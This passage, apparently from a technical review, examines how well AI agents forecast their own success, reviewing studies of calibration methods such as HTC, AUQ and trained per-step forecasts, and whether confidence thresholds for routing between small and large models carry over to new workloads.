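Accepting every contract therefore earns nothing, and so does accepting half of them at random. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

Every model's average forecast stayed above 50% through all nine contracts, despite the failures in its context. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. It had started to require a higher forecast before accepting a contract. An operator with past results can make the same adjustment by raising a cascade's threshold, without relying on the model to learn it.

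The models' decisions were sensible given their forecasts. Nearly all of them fit a simple rule, which is to accept when the forecast is above a threshold that depends on how much money the model has. Barkan and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence. They assume that a model is indifferent when its forecast equals the threshold p, and use this to work out the value u(w) that it places on having w dollars:

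p[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)[u(w) − u(w − 1)]

In their results, u always increases with w, as it should for anyone who prefers more money. But any threshold between 0 and 1 would produce this result, because both sides of the equation must have the same sign. The only evidence that the models decided sensibly is therefore that they kept to a threshold.

That evidence is also limited because the model wrote its forecast just before its decision, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number. Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment with inserted sentences shows that a written statement of confidence can change what a model does next. The thresholds were also above the 50% break-even point, which offset some of the overconfidence. This caution may have come from the prompt's instruction to decline contracts unless confident. Still, the results suggest that the problem lies in the models'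 forecasts rather than in how they use them.

### How search and code affect confidence

Different tools may affect an agent's confidence in different ways. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search tool with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings.

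| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (factual) | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

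Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The agent may then trust its answer because it searched.

This is plausible, but the search questions were all factual and the code questions all mathematical, so the difference could come from the subject instead of the tool. Giving the model both tools on the same questions would separate the effects of subject and tool. Code also had a modest effect, since the model still stated about 87% to 89% confidence in wrong answers after training.

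With either tool, the model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. After training, the AUROC was 0.60 on both sets of factual questions, 0.49 on AIME 2024 and 0.62 on MATH-500. Xuan and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model for this comparison and say it is unclear how the effect changes with scale. A code interpreter doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence in larger models, since Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet agents could run code and still became more overconfident.

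### Forecasts by newer models

The coding experiments by Kaddour and Barkan used models available by February 2026, and the long ALFWorld runs used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Experiments from autumn 2026 show that newer and larger models are still overconfident.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, with two 9-billion-parameter models on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal. Before starting a task, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The paper compared the average of five estimates per task with the success rate over up to 32 attempts, which is much more precise than a rate based on a single run.

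| Model | Overconfidence, easier benchmark (points) | Overconfidence, harder benchmark (points) | Brier score, easier benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 | 0.40 |

On one task, GLM and Qwen both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. This is a problem for cascades, which depend on the small model's forecast. GLM's forecasts were much closer to its results than the other models' were. Still, forecasting each model's overall success rate on every task would have scored slightly better than GLM's forecasts (0.20) and much better than Tmax's (0.25) and Qwen's (0.24). The study doesn't report AUROC, so it shows how inflated the forecasts were but not how well they ranked tasks.

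Repeating a run may give a better signal of success than asking the agent, but it takes more compute. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), agreement among repeated runs ranked the outcomes of airline tasks better than self-reports did for all five models tested, although the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

The broadest test of late-2026 models is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks included designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. Agents could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. Scores were scaled so that the starting solution gets 0 and an estimate of what is achievable gets 100, so the agents had to forecast a score instead of a probability of success.

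After each run, the same model read the log and forecast its hidden score. All 14 models overestimated their scores on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon, with a mean of 21. They also gave a range meant to contain the score 80% of the time. The score fell within that range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

The main reason was that the agents expected their work to do almost as well on the hidden cases as on the ones they could see. They forecast a difference of 5.5 points, and the actual difference was about 18. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated. This suggests that a router can't use an agent's stated doubts to identify the runs where its forecast is too high.

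The forecasts still contained useful information. Cole and colleagues compared eight attempts by each model at each task. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast improved on choosing at random by 41% as much as always choosing the best attempt would have. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this, because each choice was among attempts at the same task.

Current models' forecasts are therefore informative for choosing among finished attempts, even though they are far too high. The score on the visible cases did somewhat better, achieving 50% of the possible improvement, so an operator with good test cases may gain little from also asking the agent. Deciding which tasks to escalate requires comparing forecasts across tasks, and those forecasts may be inflated by different amounts. On two tasks where the hidden cases came from unfamiliar machines or regions, agents forecast scores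 of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33.

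## Methods that estimate or train confidence over a whole agent run

An untrained agent's forecast of its own success is usually too high and often predicts poorly which runs will fail. Researchers have tried to get better estimates by fitting a separate model to the record of a run, making the agent react to its own doubts, or training the agent on how its runs ended. SAUP and UProp also score whole runs, but neither produces a probability of success.

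### Fitting a model to the record of a run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, don't ask the agent anything. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), predicts success from the token probabilities that the model produced during the run. Software reduces each step to a few numbers, such as the average probability of the tokens the model chose and how much that probability fluctuated. From these it computes 48 features of the run:

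- 19 describe changes during the run, such as the largest drop in average confidence from one step to the next.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the confidence was.
- 5 describe size, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

The score is a logistic regression on the features xᵢ:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

The method fits the weights wᵢ and the constant b to the outcomes of past runs. With 48 features and only a few hundred runs, the weights could easily fit noise, so the method penalises large weights. One version keeps all the features. The other, HTC-Reduced, sets many weights to zero, which left an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark. On SimpleQA, neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input predicted worse and less consistently when trained on only 100 to 400 runs.

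The main experiment used agents built on GPT-4.1 that could search the web and run Python code. There were about 500 runs per benchmark, except for GAIA, which had 165 and consists of assistant tasks that need planning and several tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. The researchers always tested the confidence model on runs they had not used to fit it. The table shows results for HTC-Reduced on all eight benchmarks, and for the agents' stated confidence on the three where the researchers tabulated it.

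| Benchmark | HTC: ECE | HTC: AUROC | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.121 | 0.655 |
| GPQA | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.729 | | |
| StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.665 | | |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.749 | | |
| MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.816 | | |
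| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.686 | | |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC's AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of stated confidence. On HLE, ECE fell sharply but AUROC barely rose. HTC's Brier score of 0.090 there suggests that only about a tenth of the runs succeeded, so HTC could be well calibrated by giving nearly every run a low score. In one example, the agent miscalculated the frequency of the last note of a German folk song. The average token confidence in its last step was 0.973, and HTC lowered this to 0.052, but a low score is right for almost any HLE run.

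### Applying the fitted model to unfamiliar tasks

Fitting HTC requires runs with known outcomes, so an operator with a new workload would like to reuse a model fitted on another. Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested such reuse by fitting HTC on one benchmark and applying it unchanged to others.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | AUROC | ECE if fitted on the target | AUROC if fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
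| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The reused model was sometimes slightly better than one fitted on the target, but its calibration was very poor on GPQA and HLE. The researchers attribute the HLE result to different patterns of reasoning. HLE's much lower success rate is a simpler explanation, since the reused model ranked HLE runs exactly as well as the model fitted on HLE. Only the scale of its confidence scores was wrong, and an operator could correct that with a modest number of graded runs. On GPQA its ranking was also worse, which is harder to fix.

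They also fitted a general model on seven pooled benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a model fitted on GAIA itself, and they call this highly promising. But its AUROC was 0.647, lower than the GAIA model's 0.686, and its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every run always scores. It's also unclear whether pooling helped, since a model fitted on MMLU-Pro alone ranked the GAIA runs better, with an AUROC of 0.679.

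When the researchers fitted and tested the model on 3,446 runs from all seven benchmarks together, the AUROC was 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. This is probably because the model can predict failure from features that identify a run as HLE, rather than from how the run went. No single group of features was essential. The five size features alone reached 0.783, the lowest of the four groups, and removing them from the full model lowered its AUROC only to 0.842.

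HTC also needs the complete run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu prove that the best possible forecast can only improve as more steps become available, and suggest building a version that gives early warnings. But the proof concerns an ideal forecaster, so it doesn't show how much a fitted model could learn from the first few steps.

### Feeding stated confidence back to the agent

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's stated confidence to change what the agent does next, whereas a score computed after the run comes too late to prevent a mistake. At each step of the method, called AUQ, the agent produces an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation of its doubts.

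The agent's confidence and explanation stay in its memory. If the agent was unsure at step 4 whether a drawer contained the right object, it can still read that doubt at step 10. No rule blocks any action, but the researchers expect the recorded doubts to make the agent gather information instead of committing to a plan.

The other mechanism is reflection. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.80 and 0.95, the software holds the action back and asks the model to address the concern it described. The model produces three alternatives and can revise each one up to three times. The software then picks the action a with the highest score

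S(a) = (1/3) Σ cₖ

where the sum covers the alternatives that propose a, and cₖ is the stated confidence in each. Suppose two alternatives are to open the fridge, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, and the third is to go to the sink, with 0.95. Opening the fridge scores 0.50 and going to the sink scores 0.32, so the agent opens the fridge. If the winning score is below the threshold and the agent has been working from only its last five steps, the software supplies the full history and repeats the reflection.

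To evaluate confidence over a whole run, the AUQ study reduces it to one score in three ways: the last value, the average and the lowest value. For a run with confidences of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, these scores are 0.95, 0.82 and 0.60. The study tested AUQ on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Environment | Agent | Success | AUROC, last | AUROC, average | AUROC, lowest |
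|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Ordinary | 63.6% | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| ALFWorld | Memory only | 65.7% | 0.963 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| ALFWorld | Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.958 | 0.856 | 0.774 |
| ALFWorld | AUQ (both) | 74.3% | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.791 |
| WebShop | Ordinary | 29.3% | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| WebShop | Memory only | 31.4% | 0.865 | 0.775 | 0.725 |
| WebShop | Reflection only | 38.6% | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.710 |
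| WebShop | AUQ (both) | 42.9% | 0.888 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

The last confidence reported in a run ranks runs best by far, even for the ordinary agent, but it is the least useful for routing because the outcome is nearly settled by then. For example, the agent may be about to put the right object in the right place, or it may still be searching at the limit of 50 steps.

The lowest confidence matters more to a router because software can act on it during the run. Escalating a run whenever its lowest confidence is below a threshold is the same as escalating at the first step that falls below it. Keeping doubts in memory raised the AUROC of this score from 0.667 to 0.807 on ALFWorld, although the agent completed only three more tasks. Some of the ranking may still come from run length, because a longer run has more chances to include a low value. AUQ also reduced the calibration error (ECE) of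 the lowest confidence from 0.255 to 0.093 on ALFWorld and from 0.329 to 0.210 on WebShop.

Reflection produced most of the gain in success. On ALFWorld, AUQ completed 20 of the 51 tasks that the ordinary agent failed (39%) and failed 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent completed (6%). Zhang, Choubey and colleagues describe these results as 14.3% of failures corrected and 3.6% of successes lost, but those percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. In one of the 5 lost runs, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. Reflection then raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent left to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

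The researchers also found that reflection often increased confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones. They call this "delusional confirmation". The agent starts out unsure, invents a plausible justification and becomes confident in it. Confidence after reflection may therefore need a different threshold from confidence before it.

Reflection also adds many model calls. In a test of different thresholds, an agent with its full history reflected on 77% of steps and completed 92.1% of tasks at a threshold of 0.90, compared with 35% and 87.1% at 0.80. Its initial confidence averaged about 0.81 at the higher threshold. The researchers count about one extra call per reflection, but if each reflection samples three alternatives, the agent made at least 3.3 calls per step at the higher threshold, compared with one for an ordinary agent. AUQ finished easy tasks in 13.7 steps instead of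 16.2, but that offsets only a small part of the increase in calls.

When AUQ escalates a step, the same model does more work on it. An operator could use the same trigger to call a larger model, but the experiments don't test that. The experiments also used large models, and the researchers warn that stated confidence is less reliable in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which are the ones an operator would most want to put first in a cascade.

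### Rewarding each forecast against the final outcome

AUQ relies on the model's existing ability to judge its progress. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara tries to train that ability. After every action, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B states how likely it is that the whole run will succeed. RLCR trains a model's confidence against the answer it has just given, but this method trains every forecast against the outcome of the run. If the agent fails at step 30, training scores all 30 forecasts against a failure.

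The main part of the reward for a forecast c is

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.80 in a failed run earns 0.36, and a forecast of 0.20 earns 0.96. As with RLCR, the expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability of success, given everything that has happened so far.

The labels cost nothing extra, because this kind of reinforcement learning already makes several attempts at each task. In live training there were six. The update for each step depends on

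A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄)

where Ȳ and r̄ are averages over the attempts. The agent therefore learns to repeat actions from attempts that succeeded and forecasts that earned more than average.

Two of the four rewards in the live experiment include a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest when the forecast c is 0.5 and discourages forecasts of 0 or 1. The bonus shifts the best forecast from the true probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. If the agent's chance of success is 6%, its expected reward is highest when it forecasts 19%.

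### Results on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text-based adventure games. In these runs, the agent's outputs didn't affect what happened next. The table compares the AUROC of the forecasts with that of two alternatives that need no confidence training. One is a regression that uses only the step number and output length. The other is the untrained model's token entropy, with lower entropy counted as higher confidence.

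| Environment | Forecast, untrained | Forecast, trained | Step number and length | Token entropy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest forecasts came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step, up from 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

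Part of the improvement came from the model learning to write a confidence number at all. The untrained model often left it out, and the software then recorded 0.5. On the steps where the untrained model did write a readable number, its AUROC was already 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld.

Step number and output length predicted success better than the trained forecasts did in two of the three environments. With the influence of both predictors removed, the trained forecasts still had AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.811, while the untrained forecasts were near chance, between 0.479 and 0.534. Training therefore added information beyond step number and output length.

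Token entropy is a stronger alternative to the trained forecasts than the paper's discussion suggests. Hathidara points out that the forecasts beat the trained model's token entropy, but training had made that entropy worse. On ALFWorld, the untrained model's entropy beat the trained forecasts, both before and after adjusting for step number and length. An operator who can read token probabilities might do as well there without training. The WebShop results are less certain because they include only about 20 steps from successful runs.

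### Why the fall in calibration error is misleading

The live experiment trained the agent on its own ALFWorld runs and tested it on 128 new tasks. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward. A control agent, rewarded for stating a confidence number but not for its accuracy, had an ECE of 0.429.

Much of this improvement came from learning how rare success is. The agent succeeded in only 20% of its runs. Failed runs also lasted longer, so 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The untrained agent's average forecast of success was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% at every step would have an ECE of about zero.

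The Brier score, which fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, supports the same conclusion. Depending on the agent, between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and forecasting that percentage at every step would have produced scores in the same range. Over whole runs, the trained forecasts were therefore about as accurate as a constant forecast.

The bonus for avoiding extreme forecasts explains why some of the trained agents were less well calibrated than others. For a success rate of 5.7%, the formula gives an average forecast of 18%, and an agent trained with the bonus averaged 16%. The two rewards that included the bonus led to an ECE of about 0.115. The other two instead encouraged forecasts to spread around the average for the task, and led to an ECE of about 0.054.

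The evidence of learning is better in the first three steps, when runs that will succeed still make up 20% of the total. A constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.16 on these steps, and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. The AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for the control. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

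### Learning which tasks will fail

A forecast can rank runs well because some tasks are easier, because some attempts are going better, or because runs that reach late steps tend to fail. To separate these explanations, Hathidara computed AUROC over different sets of comparisons. Comparing only attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty, and comparing those attempts only at the same step also removes the effect of the step number.

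| What the AUROC compares | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Average forecast per task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task and step, whole run | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |
| All runs, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| Attempts at the same task, first step only | 0.529 | 0.450 to 0.602 |

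The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but there is no clear sign that it became better at recognising which attempts at a given task would fail. Hathidara's main test, chosen in advance, compared early attempts at the same task, and none of the four rewards passed it. Only 15 to 20 tasks per agent had both successful and failed attempts, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

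The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward at every step, including the first, favours the attempt with the lowest forecast, so the agent learns to associate that task with failure. When three of the six succeed, all the attempts look identical at the start, so the best first forecast for each is about 50%. The agent can learn to tell them apart only from later steps.

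The ALFWorld forecasts in the study by Lin and colleagues did much worse than a step count. They may still have carried a little information about the current attempt, since Hathidara's untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.633 at the same task and step. However, that agent used a different model.

TextWorld may be an exception. After live training there, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. But the control agent, which got no reward for accuracy, did at least as well over the first three steps (0.517, compared with 0.506), so Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward.

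For a router that decides before a task starts, the main benefit of training is an earlier useful forecast. In a test where the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, its first forecast was exactly 50% for every task. The trained agent's first forecast, made before it has seen the result of any action, is somewhat useful, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. By the third step, however, the untrained agent was about as good at choosing tasks as the trained one. Keeping the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 36%, which training didn't raise.

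That choice is still useful, whichever agent makes it. The kept half contains about 90% of the agent's successes, and escalating the other half escalates about 60% of the failures (s = 0.60 and f = 0.10 in the cascade formulas). But almost two thirds of the kept tasks would still fail, because the agent is weak.

These forecasts are much less helpful for deciding when to intervene during a run. If an agent sometimes completes a task, the router has to detect whether the current attempt is going wrong, and an AUROC of about 0.6 is a poor basis for that decision. Over the whole run, step count separated successful from failed attempts at the same task better than the untrained agent's forecasts did (0.750 against 0.651), so an operator may do better to escalate any run that exceeds a certain number of steps.

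These results come mainly from one small model with one training run per reward. With a model twice the size, the AUROC on ALFWorld rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the increase was not statistically clear.

### Escalating individual actions on a computer

A router can also leave the run with the small model and send only the difficult actions to a larger one. This is attractive for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop from screenshots using clicks and keystrokes. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that failed runs take about 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for one small model and 2.5 times for another. At the 2.8 ratio, if half of the runs fail, they use 74% of all steps, so waiting until the end of a run to escalate wastes a lot of work. Having a large model check every step would avoid this, but would also cancel much of the saving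 from using a small one.

*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating confidence from the small model's token probabilities instead of having the agent state it. The small model proposes an action, and the software averages the logarithms of its token probabilities. If the average is ℓ, the confidence is (ℓ + 3)/3, so an average of −0.45 gives 0.85. If the confidence is below a threshold, the action goes to the large model. The threshold ranges from 0.80 for easy actions to 0.92 for hard ones. The software estimates difficulty by comparing the instruction and a small piece of the screenshot with stored examples.

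Liu and colleagues measured savings only on text tasks, such as running shell commands and answering questions about a company's software. Over 20 turns, routing between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 139-billion-parameter one cut the cost by 69%. Adding notes from earlier work to the prompt raised the small model's confidence from about 0.83 to 0.96 on questions such as who leads the team. With a threshold of 0.85, every turn then stayed on the small model, which saved 86%. With the usual threshold of 0.93, only 14% of turns would have stayed there. They report no loss of quality but give no accuracy figures.

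The savings for computer use are projections. The researchers combined escalation rates guessed from the text tasks with published accuracies on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, where the small model is right 29.0% of the time and the large one 43.6%.

| Scenario | Actions escalated | Projected saving | Projected accuracy | Accuracy from the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
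| No notes from earlier work | 35% | 52% | 42.1% | 34.1% |
| With notes | 15% | 70% | 41.3% | 31.2% |
| With notes and difficulty estimates | 10% | 78% | 42.8% | 30.5% |

The projected accuracies don't follow from the formula in the paper's appendix, which averages the two models' accuracies, weighted by how many actions each handles. That formula gives a loss of 9 to 13 percentage points, rather than one or two. It is pessimistic because it in effect assumes that actions are escalated at random, but even a perfect signal couldn't achieve the last projection. Escalating 10% of actions can correct at most 10% of them, so accuracy can't exceed 39.0% unless the notes make the small model more accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this for computer use.

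They also point out that a model could have high confidence even when it is very unsure where to click. Most of the tokens in a click command are fixed formatting, which the model produces with near certainty. The coordinates, which determine whether the click is right, are a small part of the average.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what an operator has to provide and in how early they produce a score.

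| Method | Runs with known outcomes | Token probabilities | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTC | a few hundred, ideally from the same workload | yes | after the run |
| AUQ | only to choose a threshold | no | at every step |
| Hathidara's training | several attempts at each training task, and access to the model's weights | no | from the first step |
| Liu and colleagues' routing | only to choose thresholds | yes | at every step |

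An operator without access to a model's weights or token probabilities can use only AUQ. There is good evidence that AUQ's reflection helps an agent complete more tasks, but no direct evidence that its confidence can be used to decide when to call a larger model. An operator who has token probabilities and a few hundred graded runs can use HTC, which is better tested for deciding whether to accept a finished result. HTC works for tasks such as research questions, where the operator can discard the answer and start again with a larger model. It can't prevent mistakes such as sending a wrong email or placing a wrong order, because it scores the run only after the agent has acted.

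## Evidence on whether tuned results carry over to deployment

HTC, fitted on one benchmark, sometimes ranked runs on another just as well but gave badly wrong probabilities. Any confidence-based router can have this problem, because someone has adjusted it using examples from a particular workload. An operator may have tuned:

- the prompt that asks for the confidence
- the threshold
- the mix of questions used to train the model's confidence
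- the calibration map, which converts raw scores into probabilities

A cascade can become less accurate on a new workload even if its confidence signal works as well as before. In the earlier example, the threshold escalates 80% of the small model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Suppose the new workload is harder, so the small model is right 50% of the time instead of 70%, while the large model still fails on 10% of queries. The share of accepted answers that are wrong doubles from 10% to 20%. The cascade's cost rises from 0.48 to 0.60, and its error rate rises from 9.8% to 15%, so a threshold chosen to match the large model's accuracy no longer does.

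### The same threshold on new data

In the Khan Academy trial, Burleigh chose each threshold on the same decisions used to evaluate it. Burleigh acknowledges that a real deployment would need separate data. To check how much this had inflated the results, Burleigh chose the threshold on four fifths of the decisions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. The average kappa of each cascade stayed within 0.002 of the original figure, and the thresholds barely changed.

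This rules out sampling luck as an important problem, but all five parts of the data came from the same four mathematics problems and the same prompt. So it doesn't show how well the thresholds would work on a new subject or with a reworded question. Burleigh says the method must be tested with other prompts before it is used in production.

A threshold chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another. With the same prompt and decisions, the chosen thresholds were 0.77 for Claude Haiku, 0.80 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.99 for Gemini Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite's confidence was so high that a threshold of 0.77 would have escalated almost nothing. An operator who replaces the small model has to choose the threshold again.

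Calibration often doesn't transfer between tasks. RLCR, for example, produced much better calibration on the benchmark used for training than on others. Burleigh argues that good calibration makes a threshold more likely to transfer, because a confidence of 0.77 then means the same thing everywhere, but this only helps where the calibration itself transfers.

### A threshold that helps on one benchmark and hurts on another

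*Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed confidence thresholds on several sets of web tasks. The agent receives a screenshot with numbered boxes and normally writes out an action such as "click(12)". The researchers added decision heads, small networks that use the model's internal state to predict the type of action, the box, and any text to enter. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the confidence. If it reaches the threshold, the software uses the heads' choices; otherwise, the model writes out the whole action as usual.

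The software makes the same decision as in a cascade, although it doesn't use self-reported confidence and its fallback is the same model working more slowly, not a stronger one. The researchers fixed two thresholds, 0.9 and 0.5, in early experiments on a different benchmark. The table shows the share of correct steps for their 4-billion-parameter model. The last two columns cover only the steps that the heads decided at a threshold of 0.5.

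| Test set | Model alone | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 | Heads, on their steps | Model, on the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 46.2% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 40.9% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 68.6% | 60.3% |
| Mind2Web, new domains | 44.3% | 44.4% | 44.6% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| GUIAct, single-step | 84.1% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| GUIAct, multi-step | 56.1% | 55.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 70.2% |

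The lower threshold improved accuracy on Mind2Web but reduced it on GUIAct, where Gan and colleagues conclude that the threshold should stay at 0.8 or above. The heads were right on 87.4% of GUIAct's single-step tasks, far more often than on Mind2Web, but the fallback model was even more accurate. The right threshold therefore depends on how accurate the fallback is on the new workload, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

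The strict threshold of 0.9 was safer. Accuracy on every offline test set stayed between 0.3 percentage points below and 1.4 points above the model's own. But the heads then decided only 12% to 64% of the steps, which reduced the saving.

Results also depended on whether tasks resembled the training data. On WebArena, where agents carry out whole tasks on working copies of websites, the 4B agent with heads completed 13.8% of tasks, compared with 12.5% without them. The entire gain came from 47 tasks that followed a template in the training data, such as adding a product to a wish list, where success rose from 34.8% to 41.8%. On the other 127 tasks, success fell from 4.2% to 3.4%, a difference of about one task.

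### Confidence trained on a different dataset

The most direct test of transfer for self-reported confidence used Self-REF's confidence tokens. Chuang and colleagues trained small models on OpenbookQA's science questions and then tested them on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table gives the share of MMLU questions that each model had to escalate for the cascade to match Llama 3 70B.

| Small model | Trained on MMLU | Trained on OpenbookQA |
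|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 75% |

The researchers call this "only a slight degradation", which is fair for Mistral. Llama's transferred token still did better than stated confidence or token probabilities.

But the loss is large for an operator using Llama. The small model keeps 30% of the questions instead of 61%. If its answers cost a tenth as much as the large model's, the saving falls from 51% to 20%.

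As in the main trial, part of the difference could come from the accuracy of the answers rather than the quality of the confidence. The researchers also set the thresholds from the confidence scores on MMLU, so that each threshold escalated a chosen share of the questions. The test therefore shows how well the confidence ranking transferred, not whether a threshold chosen on OpenbookQA would have worked on MMLU. Both datasets are multiple choice, so this is a much smaller change than moving from exam questions to agent tasks.

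### Thresholds chosen from other datasets

In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different team with the same lead author, tested directly whether thresholds carry over to a new workload. They compared eight confidence signals on 14 public datasets, using eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To imitate a new workload, they set one dataset aside and pooled the other 13. They divided the pooled questions into 30 bands by confidence, took 10% of each band, and used this sample to find the threshold for each escalation rate.

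On a held-out dataset, thresholds chosen without it gave nearly the same curve of accuracy against escalation rate as thresholds chosen on it. The researchers attribute this to the distribution of confidence scores, which depended mainly on the small model and the type of signal, and hardly at all on the dataset. An operator could therefore start routing a new workload without any labelled examples from it.

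That explanation also implies that the escalation rate, and so the approximate bill, carries over to new data, but the error rate does not. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.70 on two datasets, but the model answers 90% of one correctly and 50% of the other. Its confidence can't be calibrated on both. A single threshold also escalates about the same share of each, although the model's error rate is five times as high on the second. An operator who has promised a certain accuracy still needs labelled examples.

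The researchers ran this test only on perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities, and on a small classifier that took the model's internal state as input and was trained on the other 13 datasets. Both signals were among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers didn't test whether thresholds for self-reported confidence transfer.

Self-reports did worse in the main comparison. Stated confidence was consistently poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, whether the model gave it with the answer or in a second message. How well P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, worked depended on the dataset. For Phi-3.5-mini, it worked well on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith but failed on CommonsenseQA, so an operator who tested it only on arithmetic would have overestimated its reliability on commonsense questions.

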